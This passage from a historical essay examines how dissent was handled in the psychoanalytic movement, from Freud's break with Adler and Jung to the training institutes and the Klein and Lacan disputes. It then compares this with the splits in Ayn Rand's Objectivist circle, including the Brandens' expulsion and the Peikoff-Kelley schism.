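Freud wrote that summary as an opponent of the Swiss, and he expected them to say that he had misunderstood them. He supported it with the report of a patient whose analyst in Zurich had prescribed religious meditation and loving devotion to his wife. The patient had left feeling like a "poor sinner", and remarked that any pastor could have given the same advice. One disappointed patient's report is weak evidence about a treatment, but it suggests how far practice in Zurich had moved from Freud's.

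Freud and Jung ended their personal relations early in 1913. When the IPA met in Munich that September, Jung was up for re-election, and the Berlin analyst Karl Abraham suggested that those who disapproved should abstain. According to the IPA, 22 of the 52 voters abstained, too few to stop him. At the same congress Freud said he could not recognise the Swiss innovations as a legitimate continuation of psychoanalysis.

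Jung gave up the yearbook later in 1913. He resigned the presidency on 20 April 1914, writing that his views contrasted too sharply with those of most members. The Zurich society left the IPA in July. In a letter to Abraham, which Diercks reprints in German, Freud wrote that they were finally rid of "the brutal, holy Jung" and the people who parroted him.

### Who owned the name?

Freud wrote his *History* in the first weeks of 1914, while Jung was still president. Alain de Mijolla, in *On the History of the Psychoanalytic Movement*, calls it a polemic aimed at followers who had not yet chosen a side. Freud told friends that he was writing in a rage and called the text a "bomb". When he finished with Adler, he announced that he had "done with the first rogue". The *History* came out shortly before the Zurich society left.

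Freud opened by calling psychoanalysis "my creation" and claiming that nobody could know better than he did what the name should cover. He allowed the name for any research that started from resistance and transference, even if it reached conclusions different from his own. In his view, anyone who abandoned those two starting points but kept the name was trespassing on someone else's property.

An analyst could in principle pass this test and still doubt that neuroses have sexual causes, but Freud left little room for that because he regarded transference as the most unshakable proof of the sexual cause. In his view, anyone who denied the sexual origin of transference had not really accepted it.

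Freud said openly that he wanted to show that Adler's and Jung's theories contradicted the basic principles of analysis and so needed other names, and that he was not trying to refute them. He compared Jung's version to a knife with a new hilt and blade, whose maker wants people to accept it as the old one because it has the same trademark. Asking for separate names was reasonable up to a point, since patients ought to know which treatment they are getting, and Freud granted that people may think and write what they like under another label. But it also let him settle a scientific dispute by deciding who could use the word "psychoanalysis".

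### Dissent as resistance

Freud's explanation of why people disagreed with him is harder to defend. He first applied it to patients, who rejected his interpretations and gave clever reasons for doing so, which he took to be resistance. Since healthy people repress the same things, he reasoned, they would also resist when told about the theory, and he noticed that his critics used the same arguments as his patients. He wrote that this thought had saved him from bitterness in his lonely early years. After Adler and Jung left, he extended the same explanation to analysts, arguing that they could master analysis to a certain depth and then, like patients, lose it all when the next resistance arose.

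People would probably reject such claims about their childhood whether or not the claims were true, and an objection that comes from resistance may still be correct. Hostility is therefore almost no evidence about whether the theory is right, but Freud sometimes counted it in his favour, and his reasoning made Jung's popularity count in his favour too. In 1912 Jung wrote from America that his modified version of psychoanalysis had won over people who had wanted nothing to do with the original. Freud answered that this was nothing to boast about, because the more of the truths of psychoanalysis Jung gave up, the less resistance he would meet.

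Freud saw the danger of using analysis against his opponents. He wrote that it was unsuitable for polemics because it needs the consent of the person analysed and puts one party above the other, and because that person could analyse the attacker in return. He promised to use it as little as possible and to base no scientific criticism on it. He partly kept his word. One of his objections to Adler was an ordinary argument that anyone can assess: small children know nothing of the difference between the sexes, so they cannot plan their lives around contempt for women. But he also attributed Adler's theory to ambition, quoting Adler's complaint about having to stand in Freud's shadow, and linked Jung's theory to the theological past of many Swiss analysts.

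Other analysts were less restrained about colleagues who dissented. Reghintovschi cites one who reported an "undeniable regression to the anal-sadistic phase" in Otto Rank, the Vienna society's former secretary, and another who described Jung's idea of libido as a product of "anal erotism". Members who heard such diagnoses of others could expect the same if they disagreed.

### The secret Committee

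Members of Freud's inner circle also had a private arrangement for keeping doctrine unified. It came out of a 1912 conversation in Vienna between Ferenczi and Ernest Jones, a Welsh analyst. According to a 1993 New York Review of Books article on Phyllis Grosskurth's history *The Secret Ring*, Ferenczi had suggested that Freud personally analyse a few men, who could then represent him in different places and teach beginners. Jones proposed a secret council to Freud that summer.

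Freud was delighted. In his reply, quoted in No Subject's *Secret committee (psychoanalysis)*, he welcomed a council of "the best and most trustworthy among our men" to defend the cause after his death. He admitted in the same letter that the idea had a "boyish, perhaps romantic element", but said that living and dying would be easier if he knew such a group existed "to watch over my creation", according to the online essay *Sigmund Freud*.

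Jones chaired the group, and the other members were Ferenczi, Rank, Abraham and the Viennese analyst Hanns Sachs. They first met as a group in May 1913, when Freud gave each of them an ancient engraved stone, which they wore in gold rings. Each promised not to depart publicly from any fundamental tenet of psychoanalysis before discussing his views with the others. Max Eitingon, from Berlin, joined in 1919.

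This was milder than censorship, since members could still publish after talking things over. But the most influential analysts would try to settle their differences in private first, and readers could not know this. The public first learned of the Committee from a memoir Sachs published in 1944.

The Committee's first task was to isolate Jung and remove him from the IPA presidency. Later it ran much of the movement, choosing journal editors and the officers of national societies. No Subject's *Secret Committee* counts 361 circular letters among the members between September 1920 and March 1926. The IPA's history suggests that the Committee may have given the association a tradition of "oligarchy (or should one say meritocracy?)".

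The Committee broke up over Rank, one of its own members. By the early 1920s he edited the main journal and directed the movement's publishing house. Bentinck van Schoonheten dates the start of the conflict to 1922, when Abraham used a circular letter to criticise Rank's gruff tone and dismissive manner. Rank and Ferenczi then wrote a book on the aims of psychoanalysis, and in 1924 Rank published *The Trauma of Birth*. He now stressed the shock of being born and the child's first tie to its mother, whereas Freud stressed the later rivalry with the father. Rank also wanted much shorter treatments.

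Freud did not lead the attack. In an introduction to the letters between Freud and Ferenczi, Haynal writes that the two books put Freud in a difficult position, emotionally and politically, and that Abraham and the Berlin analysts, and then Jones, made it worse. Historians have generally blamed Abraham, though Bentinck van Schoonheten thinks this judgement needs re-examining. If Haynal is right, the men Freud had appointed to guard his doctrine were at first stricter about it than he was.

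The Committee dissolved in 1924. Rank broke with Freud over the following months, and Freud's daughter Anna took Rank's place when the group re-formed. In 1927 the group stopped being secret, and most of its members became the official leadership of the IPA. Sachs did not get a seat on the new executive.

Ferenczi remained in the movement but drifted away from Freud. He tried new techniques with patients, including kissing, and Freud objected. In his 1932 paper "Confusion of Tongues", he treated patients' accounts of childhood sexual abuse as true, although Freud had decided decades earlier that many were fantasies. Ferenczi died in 1933, before the disagreement became a break, and colleagues explained his late views as a regression to childhood complexes.

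### Excommunication or an ordinary parting?

Historians read these departures in two main ways, according to No Subject's *Splits in psychoanalysis*. Some see an organisation that practised "excommunication". Others point out that ideas that once seemed incompatible with psychoanalysis often returned to it. For example, Rank's interest in the early tie to the mother and in shorter treatment is now common among analysts.

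The more charitable reading fits Adler and Jung best. Both came to Freud with their own theories and did not need his permission to practise. Adler opened a child guidance clinic in 1921, and each man founded a school that still has followers. Neither lost his livelihood or went through anything like the expulsions from Ayn Rand's circle.

Some scholars doubt that theory was the main cause of Adler's break with Freud. ISPSO's *Freud as leader* presents the affair as a protest by the Viennese, who feared that Freud was abandoning them for Jung. This account fits the furious scenes at Nuremberg well, but it does not explain why Adler went on developing his theory for decades after he left. MacDiarmid and MacDiarmid trace the clash to the two men's contrasting childhoods, which might explain why each found his own theory convincing but hardly explains why they could not belong to the same society.

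A better test is whether the dissenters could have stayed if they had wanted to. Adler probably could have until early 1911, since Freud had made him chairman knowing that they disagreed, and had given his views four evenings of debate. After the decree against Adler's new group, his supporters could not stay. Jung won his election, but the secret Committee was working to remove him and Freud had publicly disowned his work. The decree and the Committee made these more than ordinary partings, but "excommunication" exaggerates what happened.

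In 1933 the German society did formally, though secretly, expel Wilhelm Reich, a politically active left-wing analyst, which also ended his membership of the IPA, according to haGalil's *Psychoanalysis and National Socialism*. But Hitler had just come to power and the society was making concessions to survive, so the case is weak evidence of how analysts treated theoretical dissent.

### The four questions

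Freud could revise his own texts. He once believed that childhood seduction caused hysteria, but gave up the theory when he found that many of the reported seductions had never happened. Other people's revisions counted as psychoanalysis only if he approved them. The movement was partly dogmatic by the definition used here, because members who dissented from the central doctrines lost their standing, but Freud could change those doctrines himself.

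Certification was informal at first. The local societies were supposed to train doctors and vouch for them, and Freud had the last word on who was an analyst. Formal training requirements came only in the 1920s, and the institutes that enforced them became important after Freud's death. Adler and Jung therefore left before the movement could threaten anyone with the loss of a qualification. They gave up posts in the movement, journals and friendships, but kept their patients.

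The movement was weakest in its use of outside evidence. Freud welcomed the Zurich word-association experiments as a bridge to experimental psychology, and reported that direct observation of children had largely confirmed his views. But he thought analysis could do without the experiments, and in the *History* he named no result that would have changed his mind. He wrote that any analysis "carried out in accordance with the rules" would support his theory against Adler's and Jung's, so an analyst who found otherwise could always be told he had broken the rules.

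## How did psychoanalysis survive its founder?

Until his death in London in September 1939, Freud had the final say on who was an analyst. No single successor inherited that authority. Training committees took it over and replaced his case-by-case decisions with fixed qualifications. No Subject dates the start of this change to the 1920s, when disputes over training began to replace disputes over theory as the main cause of splits.

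### The training analysis

A *training analysis* is the psychoanalysis that a student analyst, called a candidate, must undergo before qualifying. The idea is reasonable, since analysts who don't know their own blind spots will probably misread their patients. The rest of the usual programme consists of seminars and the supervised treatment of a few patients.

For about twenty years, analysts did not have to undergo a training analysis. According to Kirsner's *All Psychoanalysis is Local* (2012), Freud recommended a personal analysis but did not want to require one. Some of the analyses he gave lasted only a few weeks, and he spent part of that time discussing theory, the student's own patients and the politics of the group. The requirements became stricter in Berlin, where analysts opened a clinic in 1920, and Berlin's model spread. The New York society did not require an analysis until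 1937. Kirsner thinks it acted then to keep its advantage over analysts fleeing Europe, some of whom had trained others without being analysed themselves.

Traditionally, a candidate's analysis counts only if it is with a *training analyst*, a senior member whom the institute has appointed to that role. So the person who hears the candidate's most private thoughts, several times a week for years, also belongs to the body that decides whether to admit the candidate. Training analysts used to report to that body on their candidates. Institutes officially stopped this, though Kirsner maintains that it continued informally. In some institutes, analysts now stay out of any discussion of their own candidates.

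If a candidate training to be an analyst doubts that the Oedipus complex has anything to do with her anxiety, a seminar would treat her doubt as a disagreement, but her own analyst may treat it as resistance. That analyst works alongside the people who will decide her career.

The dependence continues after graduation. Most analysts are in private practice and live on referrals, which usually come from senior colleagues. In *Life Among the Analysts*, an essay on his research into American institutes, Kirsner describes members who hold back in debates because an unpopular remark might lose them a referral. Training analysts do best, because candidates have to come to them four or five times a week. Adler and Jung kept their patients when they left Freud, but an analyst in this system who offended her seniors could lose a good part of her income.

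The most striking evidence that candidates defer to their analysts comes from Anna Freud. In 1972 the New York analyst Jacob Arlow reported what she had told his institute about London, where candidates spent about two years in analysis and then chose between a Freudian and a Kleinian course. She said they always chose their own analyst's side, and she attributed this more to identification with the analyst than to insight. Her account is second-hand and has no numbers, and she led one of the two sides. Candidates who had picked an analyst because they already liked that analyst's theory would also have chosen this way. Still, if she was even roughly right, hardly anyone chose the side opposed to their analyst's after two years of study and analysis.

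### The critics and the defenders

Some of the harshest criticism has come from the top of the profession. Otto Kernberg, an American analyst who was president of the IPA in the late 1990s, wrote in 1986 that analysts too often taught in "an atmosphere of indoctrination rather than of open scientific exploration". He thought American institutes were somewhere between a seminary and a trade school, when they should be somewhere between an art academy and a university. In 1996 he published a mock manual, *Thirty Methods To Destroy The Creativity Of Psychoanalytic Candidates*. In a 2011 article he argued that institutes treat research as a threat because it means questioning the knowledge they exist to pass on.

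Douglas Kirsner, an Australian academic, interviewed more than 150 American analysts for a history of the institutes in New York, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles. In all four he found that the central fight was over who could be a training analyst. He attributes this to the lack of an agreed way to measure whether an analysis went well. Without one, he argues, a qualification rests on who analysed whom, which he calls "anointment". American rules also required training analysts to have spent at least five years mainly treating patients, which kept out most teachers and researchers.

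Kirsner's method probably biases his account towards conflict. He relied heavily on older analysts' memories of past fights, partly because the institutes were reluctant to give him documents. But he also reports that the New York and Chicago institutes became more open, that the Los Angeles institute came to tolerate its theoretical differences, and that the Boston institute and the group that broke away from it both prospered.

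Smith, in *Some Reflections on Psychoanalytic Training*, sets out two replies to criticisms like Kernberg's. The first is that hierarchy does harm only when an institute forgets the scientific and educational purposes the hierarchy should serve. That may be true, but it leaves open how to stop an institute from forgetting them. The second comes from Michael Parsons, a member of both the British and the French societies, who holds that candidates learn what analysis is by going through it, and that they need to take in their analyst's attitude to the work as well as get help with their own troubles.

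This is a good argument for requiring an analysis, but a weaker one for requiring that the analyst belong to the certifying body. Kirsner would keep the analysis and abolish the post of training analyst. Candidates would choose any analyst they liked, who would have no part in assessing them, and the institute would judge their seminar papers and supervised cases. Kernberg also wanted to separate supervision from certification. Fayek (2017), an analyst who commented on Kernberg's proposals, thought the deciding factor was the analyst's character rather than technique. If so, written papers can't replace knowing a candidate personally, and insiders have a defensible reason to keep much of their power.

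### Klein and Anna Freud in London

Melanie Klein, who had worked in London since 1926, analysed very young children. She believed that babies in their first year already have unconscious fantasies of loving and attacking their mother, and feel something like guilt about it. Anna Freud thought Klein was crediting babies with abilities that children acquire years later. The two had disagreed at a distance since the 1920s. In 1938 the Freuds fled Vienna for London and joined the society in which Klein was the leading figure.

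The dispute between Anna Freud and Melanie Klein could have ended in Klein's expulsion, according to Steiner's *Controversial Discussions (Anna Freud-Melanie Klein)*. Klein's daughter was among her fiercest critics. The British Psychoanalytical Society asked the Kleinians to defend their views in four papers, which they circulated in advance. Members commented in writing and then debated the papers at eleven meetings, by the society's count. Ernest Jones, who had once proposed the secret Committee to guard Freud's doctrine, chaired the body that received the papers.

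The debates left the theoretical dispute unresolved, but Anna Freud, Melanie Klein and Sylvia Payne, a British analyst who belonged to neither camp, agreed on how to train analysts. Under their 1946 agreement, which the British Psychoanalytical Society reprints on its website, a single committee selected and qualified all candidates. Candidates could take Course A or Course B, and Course B followed Anna Freud's wishes. They all heard the same lectures except those on technique, and in the third year they all attended seminars led by teachers from both courses. A candidate's first supervisor came from the candidate's own group. If the candidate's analyst was a Kleinian or a member of Anna Freud's group, the second supervisor had to come from the unaligned "middle group".

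McClean (2020), in *The Intolerance of Diversity in Psychoanalytic Institutes*, argues that the dispute was really about who could teach candidates, and so who would become an analyst. That would explain why the bargain worked, since each side could go on training analysts without winning the argument. But Edward Glover, one of Klein's chief opponents, resigned from the society.

### Lacan in Paris

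Jacques Lacan, a French psychiatrist, presented his work as a return to Freud and held that the unconscious is structured like a language. His conflict with the IPA was more about session length than about his theory. He varied the length of his sessions and often ended them early, whereas the IPA expected a fixed length and a set number of sessions a week.

In 1953 a fight over control of a new training institute split the Paris society. Lacan went with the group that left. Its members then learned that they had also left the IPA, and they applied to rejoin. The IPA took twelve years to recognise the group's training analysts, and made Lacan's exclusion a condition. His colleagues struck him off their list of training analysts in 1963. He could still practise and lecture, but an analysis with him no longer counted towards an IPA qualification. Lacan compared this to excommunication, and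 in 1964 he founded his own school.

The London dispute was easier to contain for several reasons. London had a substantial group of members who followed neither woman and could serve as chairmen, mediators and second supervisors. Training was also easier to divide, because two courses can teach different theories of infancy and still share the rules on session length. Lacan rejected those rules, so a separate track for him would have meant certifying a training that the IPA considered inadequate. The IPA had a practical reason for concern, since an analyst who cuts sessions short can take on many more candidates. Finally, the British settled the matter among themselves and had to go on meeting each other afterwards, while the French were applicants to an outside body that could set the terms.

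Steiner also gives some credit to the British members' cultural background, which is plausible but hard to test. Two cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. A third suggests that even a dispute over theory can split an institute. In New York in 1941, Karen Horney, who stressed culture where Freud had stressed instinct, lost her place in the institute and founded a rival association. ISPSO's *The intolerance of diversity in psychoanalytic institutes* attributes such splits partly to members' strong ties to their analysts and supervisors. Members in London had such ties too, but the 1946 agreement accommodated them by letting candidates stay on their analyst's side.

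Lacan's school ran into the same problem as the body that had excluded him. In 1969 three prominent members left in a conflict over training and formed a "Fourth Group". Lacan dissolved the school in 1980 and died the following year, and his followers split into many small groups, most of them short-lived.

### Who controlled Freud's papers?

Anna Freud controlled much of what the public could learn about her father, as the guardians of Ayn Rand's papers later did with Rand. According to a hostile account in The New York Review of Books, the leading analysts after the war wanted an image of Freud that all the quarrelling schools could honour. In 1947 Helen Puner published an independent biography that traced his ideas to his peculiarities. Anna Freud responded by commissioning an official biography from Ernest Jones, and showed him documents that she largely withheld from everyone else.

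The most sensitive documents were Freud's letters to Wilhelm Fliess, a Berlin doctor who was his closest friend in the 1890s. Anna Freud and two other analysts published a selection with many cuts. The letters bear on how Freud came to his central theory. He later said that he was led to the Oedipus complex when his patients' reports of abuse by their fathers turned out to be fantasies. The review argues that the letters and Freud's papers of 1896 contradict this, and that Freud had tried and failed to convince his patients that they had been abused. If that is right, the patients never supplied the stories he later reinterpreted, and the theory began with much weaker evidence than he claimed.

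The analyst Kurt Eissler founded the Sigmund Freud Archives in New York in 1951 to collect letters and interviews, which he deposited in the Library of Congress. Many stayed closed for decades. Around 1980 Eissler picked Jeffrey Masson, a Sanskrit scholar who had trained as an analyst, as his successor, and Anna Freud allowed Masson to edit the complete Fliess letters. Masson then argued in public that Freud had abandoned the seduction theory because he lost his nerve, and had betrayed patients who were telling the truth. The Archives dismissed Masson in 1981.

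Masson's dismissal looks like a punishment for heresy, though an archive might also hesitate to keep a director who was attacking its subject in the newspapers. The complete letters still came out in 1985 under his editorship, but they did not clearly vindicate him. Masson and Freud's defenders both assumed that the patients had reported abuse, which many later critics dispute.

Loyalists were still trying to manage Freud's reputation in the 1990s. When the Library of Congress planned a Freud exhibition, it chose only loyalists as advisers. Several dozen scholars, including some analysts, asked it to add one independent adviser. The library postponed the show, citing a lack of money. The French historian Élisabeth Roudinesco then gathered 180 signatures for a petition that called the critics inquisitors. The exhibition opened in 1998 with the critics' cooperation.

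Nobody has that sort of control now. Freud's copyright expired in most of Europe at the end of 2009, so anyone there can publish a rival translation, and the Library of Congress has put a large part of its Freud papers online. The Revised Standard Edition of 2024, edited by the analyst and neuropsychologist Mark Solms, keeps James Strachey's standard English translation as its base, marks the changes, and adds texts that Strachey left out. King and Steiner's *The Freud-Klein Controversies 1941-45* made public the papers and letters of the British society's wartime dispute, from archives that had been closed.

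### What is Freud's standing today?

According to Kirsner, analysts chaired half the psychiatry departments in the United States until the late 1960s. The best numbers on what happened next come from *Is the Influence of Freud Declining in Psychology and Psychiatry?* (Yeung, 2021). Yeung searched the Web of Science, a large database of academic papers, for papers citing works by "Freud S" dated 1880 to 1950, and found 42,571 from 1956 onwards. Yeung then calculated the share of each field's papers that cited Freud each year.

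| Field | Earlier share of papers citing Freud | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | 4–4.5% in the late 1950s | just under 0.5% in the 2010s |
| Psychology | about 3% in the late 1950s | about 1% in the 2010s |
| Psychoanalysis | 10–20% before the 1980s | 25–30% since the 2000s |

Excluding psychoanalytic journals cuts the psychology figure by about half. In literary studies, the share rose slightly. Yeung cites a survey of American undergraduate courses which found that humanities departments taught 60% of the courses with psychoanalytic content, while psychology departments taught 14%.

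These figures measure attention to Freud, so a paper that calls him a fraud counts as much as one that builds on his work. The database also expanded its coverage abruptly in some years, which could dilute the percentages. Yeung points out that a field may stop citing someone because it has absorbed their ideas so thoroughly that nobody names the source. Admirers of Korzybski make the same argument about him, and it is just as hard to check for Freud. But absorption alone is unlikely to explain a fall of almost nine-tenths in psychiatry, because psychiatrists turned to drugs and shorter treatments over the same decades.

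The rise in citations of Freud within psychoanalysis is more surprising, because researchers in most sciences cite the founder less as the field develops. Perhaps analysts cite him more because, as their theories diverged, he was the one author they still had in common.

The decline varied from place to place. Haslam and Ye (2019), in *Freudian Slip?*, counted psychoanalytic terms in Google's collection of scanned books. In English the terms rose steeply from the 1940s and fell just as the 1990s began, also steeply. In French they rose from the 1960s and levelled off from the 1970s, at a markedly higher frequency than in English. The IPA had shut out France's best-known analyst, but the schism evidently did not ruin the subject's popularity there.

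### Did the institutes soften the doctrine or preserve it?

Weisz (1975), in *Scientists and Sectarians*, argued that psychoanalysis had behaved as a sect. Wallis used that word for a group that claims to be the only path. In this sense, the label fits the years of the secret Committee fairly well, and it fit some institutes long afterwards. In 1953 Robert Knight, the president of the American Psychoanalytic Association, complained that colleagues were calling one another orthodox or deviant, terms he thought belonged to religions and fanatical political movements.

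But psychoanalysts have also repeatedly accepted ideas and groups they once rejected. They took up Rank's ideas again, though only after his death. The IPA refused for years to recognise the older of two German societies, many of whose members had drifted away from Freud, but eventually readmitted it. It now accepts three models of training.

But tolerance was only part of the reason the institutes opened up. *Beyond the Medical Model* lists the pressures on American analysts, including competition for patients, better drugs and a changed attitude to authority. Psychologists and others without medical degrees also sued the American association for the right to train, and won. The institutes became more welcoming as they lost patients and prestige, so it is hard to tell how much they would have changed if they had kept prospering.

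The training rules have loosened as well. Rao and Powell explained to members in *Educational Standards* that the American association's leaders had approved a plan in 2016 to close its standards board the following June. Institutes could then choose between a strict outside body and looser guidelines under which training analysts would not need certification. Under BPSI's *Choosing a Personal Training Analyst*, a candidate's analyst in Boston can now apply for a waiver instead of holding the post of training analyst.

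Some analysts now worry about the opposite of dogma, which *Psychoanalytic Training* (2026) criticises as "excessive diversity". Institutes that nominally follow the same model require between 285 and 1,280 hours of supervised treatment. Supervisors find it almost impossible to fail anyone, because a candidate can always name some respected analyst who would have approved of what they did. Yet the basic organisation of the institutes, including admissions, personal analysis and training analysts, has hardly changed in a century.

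The institutes therefore softened Freud's doctrine but kept his texts and their own authority to certify analysts. They did this mostly by letting rival theories coexist, which is less harsh than expelling dissenters but does little to remove errors. Klein and Anna Freud made incompatible claims about infants' mental lives, and the 1946 agreement let both sides keep teaching their views without resolving which was right.

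## How did Ayn Rand's philosophy become a closed system?

Ayn Rand's followers split into rival institutes over whether anyone but Rand could add to her philosophy or correct it, whereas the British analysts kept two incompatible theories inside one society.

Rand was born in Russia in 1905 and moved to America in 1926. Two novels made her famous, *The Fountainhead* (1943) and *Atlas Shrugged* (1957). She called her philosophy Objectivism. When a salesman asked her to summarise it while standing on one foot, she answered with objective reality, reason, self-interest and capitalism (Shermer, 1993, *The Unlikeliest Cult in History*). She held that the world is what it is whatever people think, and that reason is the only way to know it. She also held that people should pursue their own happiness without sacrificing themselves or anyone else, and that only a free market lets them do so. Rand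 thought values were a kind of fact. In her view, calling something good means that it helps a living being stay alive, so a moral judgement can be as true or false as a statement about the weather.

### The circle and its school

In about 1950 a nineteen-year-old student, Nathan Blumenthal, wrote Rand fan letters, and she invited him to her house. He brought his girlfriend, Barbara Weidman. *In the Ayn Rand Archive*, by the historian Jennifer Burns, describes what followed. The students moved to New York, and Rand followed them. Blumenthal and Weidman married in 1953 and changed their surname to Branden, which contains "Rand". Two years later Rand and Blumenthal, now Nathaniel Branden, began an affair. Both spouses consented, but Rand insisted on secrecy.

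A group of young admirers, who jokingly called themselves the Collective, spent Saturday nights at Rand's home. Alan Greenspan, who later ran the US Federal Reserve, was a regular. Reviewers harshly criticized *Atlas Shrugged*, and Branden responded by founding the Nathaniel Branden Institute (NBI) to teach the ideas behind it. Hundreds of people attended its classes, and its tape-recorded lectures reached hundreds of cities.

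Branden also practised an Objectivist psychotherapy that emphasised moral judgement and rational control of the emotions. Burns thinks it left many patients badly scarred, and Branden later told an interviewer that his books on self-esteem were a way of making amends. In his memoirs he wrote that members of the circle judged one another's character chiefly by loyalty to Rand and her ideas. Rand also judged people by their tastes. After one friend said he enjoyed Richard Strauss, she remarked that the two of them could never be real soul mates.

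### What Rand announced in 1968

Branden fell in love with another woman and hid it from Rand for more than four years. When Rand found out, she broke with both Brandens, and in the May 1968 issue of her magazine, *The Objectivist*, she published a six-page letter headed "To Whom It May Concern". She wrote that Branden had given her a written statement "so irrational and so offensive to me" that she had to end their association, and that he had concealed "ugly actions and irrational behavior in his private life". She did not describe the actions or mention that she had been his lover.

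NBI's associate lecturers then announced that the Brandens had betrayed fundamental principles of Objectivism, and repudiated them "irrevocably". Shermer believes the lecturers had no idea what had really happened, and the students knew even less. Rand was asking the students to accept a moral verdict on two people without seeing the evidence, although she had taught them to take nothing on authority. Most of those who wrote in supported her. Burns mentions loyalty oaths and threats of lawsuits. Barbara Branden's stockbroker, an Objectivist, dropped her as a client.

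Much of this story comes from memoirs by the Brandens, who had grievances against Rand. In a series of posts about her research, Burns (2009) reported that she had compared the memoirs with Rand's papers and found no major errors in chronology. She also found plenty of evidence in the papers of a repressive atmosphere at the Nathaniel Branden Institute in New York. But she thought the memoirs made it easy to forget that Nathaniel Branden had deceived Rand for years.

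Rand closed the Nathaniel Branden Institute (NBI). In a statement of policy published in June 1968, she said that Objectivism was not an organised movement and that she would never endorse a school or organisation as its spokesman. She also listed the only "authentic sources" on Objectivism: her own works, the articles in her magazines, and the books and lectures she had endorsed there. The list included the Brandens' earlier articles but excluded their future work. In *The Ayn Rand Institute & Ayn Rand Archives*, the Rand scholar Chris Sciabarra (2025) complains that writers close to Rand's heirs were stricter than she was, and for many years hardly cited the Branden essays she had approved.

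### Kelley's letter and Peikoff's reply

Rand died in March 1982 and left her estate to Leonard Peikoff, a philosopher and her most faithful student. In 1985 he founded the Ayn Rand Institute (ARI) to spread her ideas. The mood in the movement was friendlier for a few years. Then in 1986 Barbara Branden published a biography that disclosed the affair and described the pressures inside the circle. Peikoff refused to read it, and most of the movement's leaders followed him in refusing to discuss it.

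David Kelley, a philosophy professor who worked with ARI, would not denounce the book. He also spoke to a supper club run by a libertarian bookseller. Rand had despised libertarians, partly because they campaigned for freedom without agreeing on a philosophical reason to value it. Peter Schwartz, editor of the magazine *The Intellectual Activist*, wrote that Objectivists should ostracise anyone who spoke to libertarian groups. He didn't name Kelley, but Kelley recognised himself and replied with an open letter, "A Question of Sanction". In *Open Objectivism*, Kelley traces the whole debate to this exchange.

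Kelley mainly argued that error differs from evil. An idea is true or false because of its content, but good or evil only because of the thinking that produced it or the actions it leads to. Someone who wants to condemn an academic Marxist therefore needs evidence of how that person reached those views. Kelley argued that tolerance is the right attitude until there is evidence of dishonesty, and that an Objectivist might learn something from the conversation. He ended by calling Rand's philosophy magnificent but "not a closed system".

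In *Fact and Value*, Peikoff (1989) replied that this repudiated the foundations of Objectivism. He argued that every fact bears on somebody's life, so anyone who grasps a truth has to evaluate it as well. His example was a boss whose employee finds a way to double the profits. A decent boss acknowledges that the idea is correct, but also admires the effort behind it and rewards the employee. By the same reasoning, Peikoff held that a serious falsehood is bad as well as false, because it usually comes from a refusal to think and does harm when people act on it.

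Peikoff allowed for honest errors, but he thought them much rarer in philosophy than people like to believe. He wrote that the few people who honestly join a movement such as communism are almost all very young and soon leave in horror. He defended Rand's verdict that Immanuel Kant was the most evil man in history. He argued that Kant's ideas had made the mass murders of the twentieth century possible, though Kant harmed nobody personally.

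Peikoff then argued that Objectivism was "closed". Philosophy, he said, deals only with questions that people in any era can answer, so the growth of knowledge cannot change it. In his view, the author of a philosophy settles its principles "once and for all". Others may discover new implications, but their work, including Peikoff's own, is only interpretation. He compared Rand's books to the US Constitution, whose meaning, he said, not even the Supreme Court can alter. The comparison is weak, since Americans have amended the Constitution 27 times. He said people who disagreed with Rand were free to invent a new philosophy under another name. Writing as her "intellectual and legal heir", he asked anyone who sided with Kelley or the Brandens to "please drop out of our movement".

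Kelley answered in 1990 with a short book, *Truth and Toleration*, reissued in 2000 as *The Contested Legacy of Ayn Rand*. In it, he used Rand's own vocabulary against Peikoff. Rand had criticised what she called *intrinsicism*, the belief that truth reveals itself to any open mind, so that whoever fails to see it must be refusing to look. She considered it typical of religions. Kelley argued that reaching a philosophical conclusion takes a long process of thought, in which people can make honest mistakes at many points. In his view, someone who treats most disagreement as dishonest has become an intrinsicist.

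But Peikoff had good reason to ask how Kelley could ever tell that an opponent was being irrational if the content of a person's ideas never proves dishonesty. Kelley answered that moral judgement takes a lot of evidence and time, and that nobody has a duty to judge everyone they meet. People normally tell honest opponents from dishonest ones this way, but they can't use it to judge a stranger quickly.

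ARI ended its association with Kelley and, by his account, warned college groups not to invite him. He also reports that agreement with *Fact and Value* became a loyalty test for speaking at Objectivist conferences. Two ARI philosophers, Ghate and Binswanger, gave a different account in *Of Schisms, Public and Private* (2022), writing that leading Objectivists had each talked to Kelley privately beforehand, some for hours, without changing his mind. They maintain that ARI has never excommunicated anyone, and that ending a relationship imposes no penalty. That last claim is true when a customer changes shops, but it is harder to accept when a lecturer loses most of his audience.

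People who left in earlier breaks had gone off on their own, but Kelley founded a rival institute, now called the Atlas Society. Its co-founder George Walsh described it as "a home for homeless Objectivists". This was a true schism, since both institutes claimed Rand's philosophy.

### A name, or a set of principles?

Peikoff's view that "Objectivism" should name only Rand's own philosophy has a good deal in its favour. Readers want to know whether a claim is Rand's, and a philosophy that changed what Kant said would no longer be Kant's. Rand also asked for this protection herself, writing in 1980 that anyone who used the name for a philosophical mixture of their own was trying to put thoughts into her brain. Freud had made much the same complaint about Adler and Jung.

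Kelley starts from the fact that people also use the word "Objectivism" for something they believe. In a chapter reprinted in the Atlas Society's *The Contested Legacy of Ayn Rand*, he says that an open system also has limits, set by its fundamental principles. An Objectivist who gave up on reason would have left Objectivism, but one who corrected a mistake in Rand's theory of concepts would not. He defines a closed system as one with "specific articles of faith, usually laid out in some canonical text", and an authority to settle disputes. Many biologists use names as Kelley does, still calling themselves Darwinians although biologists rejected Darwin's theory of heredity long ago.

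Sciabarra points out that nobody has said exactly what the closed system includes. Rand called homosexuality immoral and rejected the idea of a woman president. If all her published opinions belong to Objectivism, very few people are Objectivists. If only the core does, someone has to decide where the core ends. Even the list of texts is unsettled. Gregory Salmieri, a philosopher who often lectures for ARI, excludes Rand's posthumous publications from her works but treats Peikoff's 1991 book on Objectivism as a "quasi-primary source". So someone still has to interpret a closed system, and after 1982 that was mostly Peikoff.

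Peikoff combined the claim that Objectivism is closed with two others, that it is true and that serious error usually comes from dishonesty. Together they imply that a member who thinks Rand was wrong about something important is probably a bad person. This combination makes his branch of the movement dogmatic in the sense used here. His rule about the name could have been harmless by itself. Someone could accept it and reject the other two claims, just as scholars regard Kant's system as finished and still criticise it freely.

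### Who controlled the papers?

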